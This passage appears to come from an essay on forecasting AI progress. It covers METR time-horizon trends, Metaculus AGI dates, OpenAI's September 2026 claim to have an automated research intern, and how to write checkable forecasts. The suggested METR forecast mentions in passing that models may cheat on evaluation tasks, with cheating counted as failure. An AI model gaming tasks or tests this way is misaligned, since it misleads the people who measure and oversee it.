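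A curve like METR's converts these shares into rough time horizons, if the middle of each band stands for the whole band. The 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. That is close to the pace on METR's own tasks, though the horizons are far shorter. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% estimate is shaky because it concerns tasks some ten times shorter than those in the data, but it agrees with Naam, who found that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly than in the forecasts. A forecaster could therefore get a fast trend or a nearly flat one from the same four percentages, depending on the success rate chosen.

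### A date that moved later while scores rose

Metaculus has a question on when the first "weakly general" AI will be publicly known. The forecasters' median date moved later between 2025 and 2026, while models set records on nearly every benchmark. On 26 July 2026, the median was August 2028.

The question requires one system that can pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner silver medal, get 90% on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen within 100 hours of play. Language models got good at the pronouns and the exam years ago, so the date now depends on the game, which few developers have a commercial reason to care about, and on the Turing test, which is modeled on a contest that ended in 2019.

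A milestone that requires passing several tests tends to have a later median date than any one of the tests, even when none of them is neglected. Suppose each of four tests has an even chance of being passed by the middle of 2027, with a standard deviation of one year, and the four dates are independent. The chance that all four will have been passed by then is only 1 in 16, and the median date for passing all four is the middle of 2028.

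When a year goes by without the event, forecasters also have to move the probability they had given that year to later years, so the median date moves later even if nobody has learned anything discouraging. Over a longer period, though, Metaculus dates for general AI have come much closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, says they went from about 50 years away to about five, counted from 2025.

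The same report shows that a forecast date can depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. In a survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Both dates were earlier than in the previous year's survey, the first by 13 years and the second by 48. No discovery in a single year could justify a 48-year change, so the respondents had probably never held a firm view about the date.

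### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. By "intern" it meant a system that works under human direction and carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

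Nobody outside OpenAI had predicted a date so exactly, but the company had advantages that a forecaster lacks. It could put more staff and computers on the project if the work fell behind. It also decided what "intern" meant, ran the measurements and chose the day of the announcement, so it could have counted a less capable system as meeting the goal.

Whether the claim is true depends on the definition. An intern who works under direction may get help along the way, and by that standard the claim is plausible. If the system had to finish half of the tasks that take a few days without help, it would have failed. In October, a month after the announcement, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and tasks of a few days are several times longer. The agents did well at watching over training runs (79%) and badly at writing the software that serves models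 to users (25%). OpenAI says that people are still central to the work.

The target was still informative, because a company that names a date has seen its own experiments and budgets, and its managers risk some embarrassment if they miss it. When OpenAI set the goal, an outsider could reasonably have concluded that the company expected large gains in research work within a year, and the rise from 13% to 35% suggests that these gains came. But the announcement cannot show that developers are good at predicting milestones that somebody else defines and tests. To turn the March 2028 target into a forecast, OpenAI would have to publish the tasks and the required success rate now and let an outside group grade the results.

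### Regular averages, irregular milestones

Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has few forecasts whose outcome is known. The cases above are a small sample, and people remember the biggest misses. In this limited record, forecasts of broad averages over a year or so have been fairly accurate, while forecasts of particular events have sometimes been too early and sometimes too late.

Averages across many tasks are easier to predict than results on single tasks because independent errors tend to cancel. If a forecaster is typically two years off about when a model will learn each of 100 tasks, and the errors are independent, the average of the 100 dates will typically be off by about ten weeks, though each separate date is as uncertain as before. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work that found this pattern on a large collection of language tasks, where compute predicted the overall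 score but not the scores on individual tasks. In practice, the errors are partly shared because a technique such as reasoning training improves performance on many tasks at once, which can change the overall trend.

Planning by trends is reasonable as long as the plans rely only on what the trends support. Time horizons grow 13-fold in two years at the slowest of METR's three rates, and about 300-fold at the fastest. Even at the slowest rate, rules written for today's systems will soon be out of date, so a regulator or a company can plan for that without knowing which rate is right.

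Critics of the METR graph object that its tasks are unlike real work, because a program can check the answers and the instructions leave little out. The trend might then hold without being evidence of progress in jobs that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI and METR's staff found none of them useful, and a score of zero gives forecasters no curve to extend. Naam's comparison supports the critics on the level of ability in real work. It supports them less clearly on how fast that ability grows, since Kwa and colleagues found similar growth on messier and tidier tasks.

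Passing the Turing test is a single event of the kind that is harder to predict, as the Finnish researchers' failed prediction showed. A trend in time horizons for programming does not help predict when a model will pass.

### Writing a forecast that somebody can check

Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for SWE-bench Verified is a good example to follow. They named the benchmark, the score and the kind of system, and gave a range as well as a central date, so anyone can now check whether they were right. Like most forecasters, they did not say how to judge the forecast if the benchmark turned out to be faulty.

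A similar forecast for the working month could be that METR will publish a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours for a publicly released model, with cheating counted as failure, on the tasks it used in November 2026. It would include an 80% range wide enough to cover doubling times of both three and seven months, and the name of someone to decide unclear cases. Without these details, two people could read the same result and disagree about whether the forecast came true.

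A forecaster's ranges can be scored only over many forecasts. About eight in ten of their 80% ranges should contain the answer. If all of them do, the ranges are too wide to be very useful, and if only half do, they are too narrow. A single hit or miss is little evidence of skill, which is another reason to be careful about judging forecasters by the reputations they gained from AI 2027 or lost over MATH.

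Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts of what will happen if governments or companies make a particular decision. These now matter in practice because Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have backed him, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump have disagreed. A one-year pause would throw off any forecast that assumed continued growth, even if the forecaster had understood the technology perfectly. To account for this, a forecaster can give one range for development at the current pace, another for an agreed slowdown, and a separate probability that the slowdown happens.
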